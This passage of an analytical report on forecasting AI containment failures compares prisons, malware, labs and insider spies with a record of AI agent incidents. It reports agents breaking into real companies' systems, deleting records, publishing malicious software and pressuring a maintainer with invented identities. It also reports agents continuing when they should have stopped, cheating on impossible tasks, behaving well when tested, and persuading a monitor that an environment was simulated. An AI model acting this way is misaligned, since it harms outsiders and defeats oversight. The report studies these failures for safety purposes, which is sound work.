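- They assume that contractors follow the rules. A transcription company lied to government auditors about its security, and a messenger without a clearance took classified pages that he was supposed to destroy.
- They let people keep what they no longer need. Two engineers kept classified or sensitive material when they left their jobs and later tried to sell it.

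All four have counterparts in AI containment. A developer may trust a model because it passed tests before release, ask an agent to report its own violations, hand a test environment to a contractor, or leave old passwords where an agent can use them.

### The chance that someone talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, approached insiders from a different direction, by asking how long a group can keep a secret. In the model, p is the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If N people know it and act independently, the chance that at least one exposes it in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of exposure within t years is then

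L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes's lowest estimate of p was about 4 in a million. Suppose 1,000 people at an AI company know a secret for ten years. The yearly chance of exposure is about 0.4%, and the chance over the whole decade is

1 − e^(−10 × 0.004) ≈ 3.9%

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable. That seems inconsistent with a 96% chance of keeping such a secret for ten years, so the conclusion must rest on a higher p or a very strict definition of "tenable".

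The formula also wrongly uses a yearly probability, which cannot exceed 1, instead of the average number of exposures per year, which has no such limit. As a result, the predicted chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, even if millions of people know the secret. Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* lists Grimes's predictions for several supposed conspiracies, and the shortest is 3.2 years. Replacing the exponent with −pNt removes the three-year minimum and leaves the 3.9% unchanged. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* also reports a basic error in the model, although its writer agrees that secrets become harder to keep as more people know them and more time passes.

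The more serious objection is that Grimes estimated p from a few secrets that had come out, which left out any that were successfully kept. His examples included the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme and the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated. If, for every secret that came out, nine equally large ones stayed hidden for just as long, p would be ten times lower, and the chance in the example would fall to 0.4%. Nobody knows the true ratio, because secrets that stay hidden, like undetected spies, can't be counted.

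Grimes's p is about 11 times the known espionage rate of 0.36 per million. The two numbers measure different events, because Grimes counted secrets that became public, while a spy wants the secret to reach only one buyer. The ratio therefore doesn't imply that the authorities catch about one spy in eleven. The two sources are also not fully independent, because Snowden exposed PRISM and also features in Herbig's study.

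### Theft from AI companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the computing systems Google uses to train and run AI models. According to the indictment, he began copying them in May 2022, and Google did not find out for more than a year and a half. The case shows that an insider can steal from a leading AI company, but it is not itself a containment failure because Ding took technical secrets rather than model weights.

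The other prominent case is unproven. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, hid a recorder in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. OpenAI staff found a device on September 30, about two days after the company thinks someone installed it. Police arrested Alfozan on October 9.

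Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the single count in November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that a judge later approved his release on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). A forecaster should record this case as an allegation and leave it out of any count of proven thefts.

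One conviction is too few to estimate a useful rate. If the leading AI companies had 50,000 employees with access to valuable secrets over five years, or 250,000 person-years, we would expect 0.09 cases at the known espionage rate. One conviction would give a rate of 4 per million person-years, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 22. That interval includes the espionage rate, so it's impossible to tell from this data whether AI staff are more likely to steal than people with clearances.

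The 1.8% in the first row of the earlier table is probably too low for theft of weights over ten years. Herbig's 37 spies came from a population the government had already screened (the CIA rejected 4.9% of the clearance applications it reviewed in 2012), and AI companies may screen less thoroughly. Model weights may also attract more determined buyers than most classified documents do.

### Employees and agents compared

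Insiders resemble AI agents most closely in having legitimate access. Unlike prisoners and pathogens, which have to get past a barrier, an employee or an agent may already have the access it needs. In the formula c = a × s + m, the share of attempts that succeed, s, is then close to 1, and the chance of a crossing depends mainly on a, how often the insider tries. Of the known spies since 1990, 72% passed information. The true share is probably higher, since successful spies are more likely to be missing from the record.

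Spies behave normally at work, and colleagues who have known them for years stop checking. An AI agent could gain trust in the same way by behaving well whenever it recognised a test. Detection is therefore slow in both cases unless someone deliberately looks for violations. However, agents have less privacy than employees, because a developer can record and replay everything they do.

Human motives transfer less well to AI agents. An agent has no debts or family abroad, so the most common reasons for spying may not apply. Its more likely motive is to finish a task more easily, which hardly appears in Herbig's data. Recruitment has a closer parallel, because an outsider can put misleading instructions in a document that the agent will read.

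The law deters people, but it may not deter software in the same way. Only 4% of the sentenced spies who began spying after 1990 avoided prison, and 68% of those whose payment is known received nothing. Most employees can see that the risk outweighs the reward. A developer can switch off or retrain a model that misbehaves, but nobody knows whether that prospect makes a model behave better or only makes it conceal its misbehavior.

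The espionage rate was not very stable even among people. In known cases, about 1.5 cleared Americans a year began spying between 1947 and 1979, five a year in the 1980s, and 1.4 a year after that. Better counts of cleared workers might change the comparison, but they are unlikely to explain a threefold rise and fall. Models change much faster than the American workforce, so their rate may be even less stable.

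The human rate is also far too low to serve as a general rate for AI crossings. At 250 working days a year, it is one known spy per 700 million working days. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, which is about 30,000 times as frequent if one run counts as a day's work. Even if the authorities caught only one spy in a thousand, the AI rate would still be 30 times as high. Part of the reason is that AI crossings, unlike nearly all espionage, can happen without any intention to betray anyone.

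### Copies that share a fault

Organisations protect secrets partly by relying on differences between people. Even if one employee is willing to steal, most others are not, and one of them may notice. Tips accounted for 22% of the known means of detection for spies who began after 1990. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they share any fault, although it may show only in certain situations.

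Failures with a common cause, like some of the mistaken prison releases, can cluster even when the average number stays the same. Suppose 10,000 employees each have a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking a secret this year, independently of each other. The expected number of leaks is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Suppose instead that 10,000 copies of a model replace them. There is a 1% chance that the model has a fault, and if it does, each copy has a 1% chance of leaking. The expected number is still one, but the chance of any leak is only 1%, and if leaks occur, there will be about 100.

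The rule that two people must approve a sensitive action is also weaker when the approvers are copies of the same AI model. A fault that makes one copy approve a theft may make the other approve it too, just as barriers that depend on the same login server can fail together. A monitor built on a different model would help, but less than expected if both models had learned the same fault from similar training data.

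Human spies are not fully independent of one another either. Velazquez recruited Montes, and the Myerses spied as a couple. Friends or relatives recruited 11 of the 27 recruits who began spying after 1990, and 21 of the 62 spies without clearances had an accomplice with access. But recruiting an accomplice is slow, and it is risky because any candidate might refuse and report the attempt, while copies of a model can share a fault without communicating.

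The long record of runs that developers can collect is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ten thousand clean runs all test the same model, and only in the situations they happened to include, whereas 10,000 employees who never leak anything each have a different character. For the same reason, copies of a model add less to a pooled estimate than the same number of independent cases would. Shared faults do help defenders in one way, because a developer that finds a fault in one copy can suspend every copy it still controls and correct them all, while catching one spy does not reform the others.

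## AI systems' own record of crossing boundaries

AI agents have now crossed enough boundaries to form their own reference class. It is the closest class available, since prisoners, worms, viruses and spies each resemble an AI agent only in part. It is also the newest, and most of its cases come from tests that were not designed to measure how often containment fails.

### Twenty-two incidents

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) lists 22 incidents from January 2025 to September 2026 in which an AI agent had, or tried to have, an effect outside the scope its operator had approved. Bouke included an incident only if the developer, the tester or a public authority had published its own account. Twelve of the incidents happened in evaluations and six in internal tests. In three more, agents reached public services from a training or evaluation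 environment. Only one incident came from ordinary use.

| Feature | Incidents (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Effect outside the permitted scope | 20 |
| Open network access | 19 |
| Agent continued rather than stopping or asking | 13 |
| Several agents involved | 7 |
| Task impossible within the permitted scope | 6 |

Developers usually write a report after something has happened, so blocked attempts seldom appear. The share of incidents with an outside effect, 20 out of 22, therefore doesn't show how often escape attempts succeed. The other two incidents were experiments designed to keep everything inside the sandbox. One of the 20, the wiped production database, was probably not a containment failure, which leaves at most 19 crossings.

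Forecasters can't count all 19 cases of open network access towards m, the crossings through boundaries left open by mistake, in the formula c = a × s + m. Bouke describes the cases as coming from environments meant to be isolated, but in one of them, a British government test, the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. In another, an OpenAI incident, models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Anthropic.

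Agents continued in 13 of the 17 cases where the report mentions whether the agent tried to stop. The other five reports don't mention it. Only one report mentions whether the agent had any means of stopping. In that case, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that a misconfiguration had disabled, and then tried to give up seven more times.

One auditor extracted most of the data. A second person answered three of the questions again for all 22 incidents, without seeing the first set of answers. The two agreed in 86% of cases on whether several agents had coordinated, in 77% on whether the agent had stopped, and in only 55% on whether the task was possible within its permitted scope. Most of the disagreements on the last question were about whether to infer an answer the report did not state. The figure of six impossible tasks is therefore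 uncertain, and nine more reports leave the question open. Bouke also warns that the list includes only the incidents the search found.

The entries differ greatly in size. One covers an intrusion by about 700 agents, and another covers several cases from a risk report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A rate based on the number of entries would depend heavily on how Bouke grouped incidents into entries.

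The list is also incomplete for recent months. Bouke gives the month of both the event and its disclosure for 19 incidents, and the median gap is three months. The latest dated events are from July 2026, although the search continued until late September. With delays that long, many incidents from August and September would not yet have been disclosed, so the list doesn't show that failures became rarer after July.

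Developers and testers disclosed 17 of the 22 incidents between July and September 2026, but at least 11 of those 17 had happened before July. The record therefore doesn't show that incidents suddenly became common that summer.

### Four cases and their detection lags

The table gives dates for four of the best-known cases, with Anthropic's four incidents split into two rows.

| Case | Happened | Detected | Detection lag | Made public |
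|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | May 2026 | by July 21 | under 3 months | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | from April 2026 | July 24 | up to 3 or 4 months | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months | September 9 |
| British government test | July 25–28, 2026 | July 28 | up to 3 days | August 4 |
| OpenAI and an Australian portal | June 18, 2026 | August 11 | 54 days | September 24 |

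In the first case, OpenAI was evaluating agents on 898 hacking tasks. The agents improvised a message board, and some of them broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Bouke reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the intrusion. METR investigated and concluded that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope". OpenAI attributed the incident to impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long tasks and the messages the agents sent each other.

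Anthropic's incidents also occurred in hacking exercises, in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Anthropic counts seven affected runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
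- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems and stopped when it realised they were real.
- The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

In the British case, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing seven models on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. A person spotted and rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert.

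In the last case, an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal in June. The incident became public in September. Bouke cites an article in The Record, a news outlet, on growing doubts about claims that the agent had hacked a Medicare portal. Published accounts do not establish whether the agent's task was possible within its limits, or whether it tried to stop.

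The lag depended on whether anyone was watching. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, although its monitoring was not designed for the evaluation. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found the first three cases within about a day. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

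### Three rates and their denominators

Two of these cases include a count of runs or transcripts (logs of what a model did). They yield three main rates, and the highest is more than five million times the lowest.

| Events counted | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs with unauthorised access to real systems | 141,006 hacking evaluation runs with possible internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
| 7 such runs | about 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 1 in 69 million |
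| 10 runs with unsanctioned actions against outsiders | 122 runs with internet access granted | 1 in 12, or 8.2% |

Anthropic's first search produced the rate of 1 in 23,500. This rate is the most useful of the three for a developer that plans similar hacking tests with similar barriers and wants to know how often a model will break into someone else's systems. With six events, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But four of the six runs attacked the same company in the same exercise. Counting those four as one event leaves three events and widens the interval to between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000.

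The seventh run came from transcripts that the first search had missed, so adding it to the original count would add an event to the numerator without adding those transcripts to the denominator. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The resulting rate of incidents per transcript was about 3,000 times lower, but this does not show that the models had become safer, because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts of work in which a break-in was much less likely.

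That search first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. Dividing the seven runs by the flagged transcripts gives 1 in 1.3 million, which is closer to a rate for work that may have touched the internet. The rate of 1 in 69 million could help forecast the number of serious incidents across all of a developer's activity, if the mix of work stays the same. Both rates are per transcript, and a single run may produce several transcripts. If each run produced ten on average, the rate of 1 in 69 million transcripts would equal about 1 in 7 million runs.

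The British rate measures only how often an agent with a hard hacking task and an open internet connection will act against outsiders. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent posted public offers of collaboration, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

The rate also averages over very different models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of the 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. A developer can't tell from the 8.2% which of these models a newly trained one will resemble.

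A forecast that uses the wrong rate would be far off. If a developer ran 10,000 hacking tests similar to Anthropic's, the rate from the first search would imply an expected 0.43 affected runs, or a 35% chance of at least one. The rate from the wider search would imply 0.00015 affected runs, and the British rate would imply 820.

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times the rate from Anthropic's first search, but the two don't contradict each other. AISI counted any action beyond the test's scope, even if it failed, while Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to real systems. The most serious attempts AISI recorded all failed. If none of its 122 runs met Anthropic's definition, the true rate of such access could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%, which includes Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500.

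Forecasters can combine an open-boundary rate like AISI's with an estimate of how often boundaries are open. For crossings at boundaries left open by mistake,

m = o × u

where o is the chance that a boundary is open and u is the chance that the agent then acts on something outside. AISI had opened the boundary itself, so its 8.2% is an estimate of u. If one test environment in a thousand were open by mistake, m would be about 8 crossings per 100,000 runs. Developers can measure o without running an agent at all, by checking the environments before each test.

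Controlled experiments can measure the other part of the formula for crossings, a × s, by recording attempts as well as successes. Bouke cites a study in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, so s, the share of attempts that succeeded, was about a half. In another study, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so s was about 13%. These figures depend heavily on the barriers and tasks the researchers chose. They are also rarely available, since only 23 of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones even in part.

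### What distorts the record

The Anthropic and British tests ran without the filters that normally stop released models from hacking. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its first three incidents. The rates are therefore probably too high for the same models in public use. They may still be about right for future tests of dangerous abilities, because testers switch off the filters to see what a model can do. These tests matter because developers run them on their newest models, before anyone knows what those models are capable of.

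Only one of Bouke's 22 incidents came from ordinary use, although public use involves far more runs. This is partly because of filters and partly because incidents are easier to detect in evaluations. A developer can search its own evaluation transcripts, but a customer whose agent misbehaves may not notice or may have no reason to publish an account.

Tasks with no permitted solution raise the rate of attempts. In OpenAI's evaluation, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates how much likelier an unsolved task was to come up than a solved one:

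(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is a ratio between tasks, not between runs, and agents may have spent more time on the unsolved tasks. In the British test, a faulty prompt sometimes led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed, so AISI doesn't think impossible tasks fully explain the rule-breaking.

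Experiments also suggest that agents cheat less when they can report a problem to a person. In one that Bouke describes, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5 programming tasks with contradictory requirements, which it could pass only by cheating. It cheated in 54% of cases, but in only 9% when it could flag the task for a person. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the agent will be able to report that a task is impossible.

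All four Anthropic incidents occurred in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Bouke's list also includes incidents with Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark in Irregular's evaluations, so one company's exercises account for six of the 22 entries. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access was the immediate cause of the first three Anthropic incidents. If all six incidents had related causes, they are closer to one observation than to six. The incident rate for developers that never used those exercises could be much lower, and Anthropic's rate could drop sharply once the two companies correct the mistake.

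Retrospective searches mainly find what they are designed to find. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, because the company wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The company discovered the gap only while preparing transcripts for METR. The later search covered far more, but anything its first stage failed to flag was not reviewed again.

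AI reviewers may also share the errors of the models they review. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. These would have caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because its reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. Separate live monitors, which can block a run, caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The share of failures a developer detects therefore depends on its monitors, and may be lowest for models whose reasoning is most persuasive.

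Disclosure is mostly voluntary, so a developer that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that does neither. Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Until they do, differences in incident counts between companies reflect openness more than safety. A United Nations panel has called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

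The record also goes out of date quickly as models and barriers change. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the results don't show how they would behave in a real one. AISI no longer grants internet access by default in these tests and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress, so the 8.2% was measured under a setup it no longer uses.

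### Two readings of the Anthropic incidents

Anthropic first described its incidents in July as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models had been told that they had no internet access and should attack a target, so they seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. They did not pursue goals of their own. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which made Anthropic somewhat optimistic that more advanced models would behave better.

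By September, Anthropic had changed its view and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. After further analysis, it identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

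Anthropic got its main evidence by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. When it made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but had assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often.

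The research model that had stopped its attack on its own continued it in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. A single case of good behaviour is weak evidence for a forecast, because the same model might act differently on another run.

A separate British investigation supports the later reading. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

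The two readings are compatible, because the harm required both an open boundary and a model that would use it. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. AISI (2026) also treats alignment failures as a contributing cause of its own incident, but maintains that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves.

Which reading is correct matters for forecasts because it determines how much a repair will help. In the formula m = o × u, closing boundaries lowers o, and better alignment lowers u. If the failures were purely operational, they should nearly disappear once developers check their environments properly. If misalignment contributed, the same models might also try to get through closed boundaries, which would raise a. Fixing the configuration would then prevent the kind of crossings seen so far but leave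 the models' tendency to attempt them.

So far, the record broadly supports the assumption, taken from the prison data, that most crossings happen at open boundaries. Most of the incidents with a known cause did, including all four Anthropic incidents. Anthropic also reported in August that its monitors had found models using misconfigurations in recent internal evaluations, but no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach the outside. However, the Hugging Face intrusion, the largest incident on Bouke's list, did involve breaking through a barrier, and it accounts for most of the agents involved in these incidents.

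### How severe the failures have been

AI systems have reached the first three of the four severity levels. There have been many attempts, including the malicious code that a maintainer refused in the British case, although developers publish few of the attempts that their barriers stopped.

Crossings without serious consequences have also occurred. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement for accessing data, and got around the limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than its earlier incidents.

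The British case mostly belongs at the second level as well. AISI found that some actions had a limited effect outside the test, but it found no evidence that they caused harm. Whether this was a containment failure is debatable, since AISI had granted internet access and had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The closest equivalent is absconding from an open prison, although prisoners know that they are not allowed to leave.

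Anthropic's incidents and the Hugging Face intrusion reached the third level, harm to outsiders. Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, and Mythos 5's software ran on other people's machines. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases, models entered the production systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

This record can't yet show what share of crossings harm outsiders. Anthropic searched for serious break-ins first and published milder cases later, and harmless crossings are the easiest to overlook. The share of harmful cases is therefore almost certainly higher among published crossings than among all crossings.

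None of these incidents reached the fourth level, lasting operation beyond the developer's control. In its first three incidents, Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape its test environment. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert. The incidents came closest to the fourth level when the effects of agents' actions continued outside the test environment, though no copy of a model was running there. The software that Mythos 5 published stayed online for about an hour, and in the British test, later agents reused an earlier agent's accounts and files.

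None of the 19 or so known crossings led to lasting operation, but this sets only a weak limit on the risk. If the crossings were independent, the 95% upper limit on the share that lead to lasting operation would be about 15%. Counting the six incidents from Irregular's exercises as one would raise that limit to about 19%. The record would also omit any copy that nobody had noticed.

The absence of such cases may reflect the models' goals more than anyone's ability to stop them. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. Copying itself elsewhere would do little to help a model finish an exercise. If later models have goals that copying would serve, the crossings of 2026 will be a poor guide to how often a crossing becomes permanent.

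## How well each class fits, and whether any fits well enough

AI's own record is closer to future containment failures than any other reference class, but it includes no case of an AI system operating for long outside its developer's control. Forecasters who care about that outcome need evidence from the other classes, so they have to judge how useful each one is.

The table shows, for each of the six questions of fit, how closely each of the five classes resembles the containment of the next generation of AI models, with the main reason for each rating. "Untested" means the class has no relevant case yet.

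| Question | Prisons | Malware | Laboratories | Insiders | AI's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it seek a way out? | Close: some prisoners plan and probe | Partial: tries only built-in routes | Poor: a pathogen has no aims | Partial: some steal, for human motives | Close: some agents cross to finish a task |
| Can it copy itself? | Poor: one body per escape | Close: copies itself, though more easily | Partial: spreads only between nearby hosts | Partial: people can't, stolen files can | Untested: no known copy has got out |
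| How strong and varied are the barriers? | Partial: layered but mostly physical | Poor: limits mostly in its own code | Partial: layered, with strict procedures | Partial: access rights, then trust | Close: same kinds of sandbox |
| Are failures detected and reported? | Poor: headcounts expose escapes | Partial: quick only if disruptive | Partial: silent infections, mandatory reports | Partial: slow, and without full logs | Close: same logs and monitors |
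| Can people recapture it? | Poor: police catch most escapees | Partial: copies survive on neglected machines | Partial: depends on the pathogen | Close: nobody can recall stolen secrets | Untested: ending the run was enough |
| Is the rate stable? | Poor: prisoners don't improve yearly | Partial: attack and defence both improve | Poor: same pathogens for decades | Partial: rate has risen and fallen | Partial: models change several times a year |

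Adding up the verdicts would be a mistake, because different forecasts depend on different questions. Pathogens have no aims, which rules them out as a reference class for estimating escape attempts but doesn't matter for estimating how far an escaped copy would spread.

A mismatch matters less when the forecaster knows whether it raises or lowers the rate. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that biology has many mandatory standards for reporting and tracking disease, and that it is clear which bodies receive the reports. AI has much less of this, so although the laboratory record has large gaps, it probably captures a larger share of failures than the AI record does. A forecaster can at least roughly correct for that difference.

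Instability is harder to correct for. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the kind of test behind the Hugging Face intrusion was normal and that the industry had run such tests for years. He said the models had since become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. A base rate from the earlier years would presumably have been close to zero, and forecasters using it would have had no warning.

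### What recurs across the classes

Human error is a common cause of containment failures in prisons and laboratories. English prisons release far more people by mistake than they lose to escapes, and reviewers attribute most published laboratory infections to staff errors.

For AI, the strength of the pattern depends on what counts as an error. Bouke found open network access in 19 of 22 AI incidents, but a reported misconfiguration in only six. Counting exposed or shared login details as errors too brings the total to 12.

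The pattern is weak for malware. At Xerox, a design flaw let the worm spread, while Stuxnet's makers deliberately made it spread aggressively. Spies act on purpose, but studies of espionage include only people who committed an offence, so they leave out an employee who sends a secret file to the wrong address. The class would therefore show no accidents even if accidents were common.

Late discovery occurs in all five classes, mainly when the failure disrupts nothing. Guards soon notice an empty cell, and companies soon notice when their computers stop working, but mistaken releases, Stuxnet, symptomless infections and spies went unnoticed for much longer. Most AI crossings also disrupt nothing. Anthropic took months to find Claude's four incidents, although it reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in them. A model that did hide its actions would probably go undetected for longer.

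Disclosure delays make recent counts too low. Bouke's median gap between an incident and its disclosure was three months. If half of the remaining undisclosed incidents became public every three months, a count of the past six months would include only about 46% of the incidents that eventually become public.

Every class also undercounts something, but this doesn't always make the rate too low. Some failures in prisons and laboratories go unrecorded, which lowers their rates. For cyberweapons, the missing cases are mostly secret operations that went to plan, so the share of overruns among known cases is too high. AI incident reports omit both unnoticed crossings, which lowers the crossing rate, and blocked attempts, which makes attempts look more successful than they are. Raising every rate to correct for undercounting would therefore make some of them less accurate.

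In four of the classes, a few events cause most of the harm. One escapee may kill a whole family, one release of a worm may produce most of the infections, one virus may start an epidemic, and one insider may take a million files. The Hugging Face intrusion likewise involved most of the agents in the AI incidents, but Scientific American describes the disclosed damage as limited. It is too early to say whether AI harm follows the same pattern, but it probably will, since an AI system could both copy itself, like a worm, and have access to a lot at once, like an insider.

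### Which part of a failure each class can inform

A containment failure has several steps: an attempt or an open boundary, the failure of the barrier, detection, spread and recapture. No class is informative about all of them.

| Class | Steps it can inform | Severity levels | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | Barrier failure, detection of clerical errors | Crossings | Spread and recapture |
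| Malware | Spread, recapture | Harm to outsiders, lasting operation | Attempts |
| Laboratories | Accidental barrier failure, detection, spread | Crossings, harm to outsiders | Attempts |
| Insiders | Detection, recapture of stolen weights | Lasting operation | Spread |
| AI's own record | Attempts, barrier failure, detection | Attempts, crossings, harm to outsiders | Recapture |

Insider cases are useful for forecasting the most severe level of failure but not the middle levels, because a theft of weights leads directly to the most severe one. Prisons are nearly the reverse, with a long record of escapes but little evidence about lasting operation afterward.

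Only AI data can show how persistent an agent will be. A prisoner caught climbing a wall usually gets closer supervision, whereas an agent whose first route fails may try another within seconds. Bouke models a run as a series of steps, each of which may end the run in a crossing or in some other way, such as finishing the task or giving up. If those chances stay constant, the chance of a crossing within K steps is

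x / (x + q) × [1 − (1 − x − q)^K]

where x is the chance that a step ends in a crossing and q is the chance that it ends the run in another way. Suppose x is 0.5%, q is 4.5% and the agent has 100 steps. The chance of a crossing is about 10%. If the task is impossible and the agent rarely gives up, q might fall to 0.5%, and the chance of a crossing rises to 32%. The barrier is no weaker and the agent is no more skilled, but it keeps going for longer.

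Developers can estimate x and q only if they log blocked attempts and decisions to stop. None of the 102 evaluations that Bouke audited released everything needed to estimate the whole process. So the class that fits attempts best still has too little data on them.

### The argument that no class will do

Some researchers doubt that reference classes can support any useful probability for the worst outcomes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways in which a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail:

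- Induction from past cases requires a reference class. Its accuracy depends on how similar the process behind the new event is to the process behind the old ones. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurer. Extinction by AI, they argue, is too far from anything in the past.
- Deduction requires a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which nobody has a comparable model.
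- Subjective judgement requires a track record. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of AI extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people trained and practised in prediction, was 0.38%.

Track records can't settle such disagreements, because scoring methods barely penalise people who overestimate very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second.

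They add that people who already worry about AI risk are more likely to work on it, so the errors these people share may make their estimates too high. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. Their conclusion applies only to public policy, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

Unlike extinction, containment failures have already happened. For attempts, crossings and harm to outsiders, AI's own record provides the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for extinction. It is a poor class in many ways, but they treat the quality of a class as a matter of degree. Their first premise still largely applies to lasting operation, because every known case comes from something other than an AI system.

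The premise about theory carries over at every level. The formula c = a × s + m only divides crossings into successful attempts and open boundaries. It can't predict how often a model that nobody has trained yet will try to escape.

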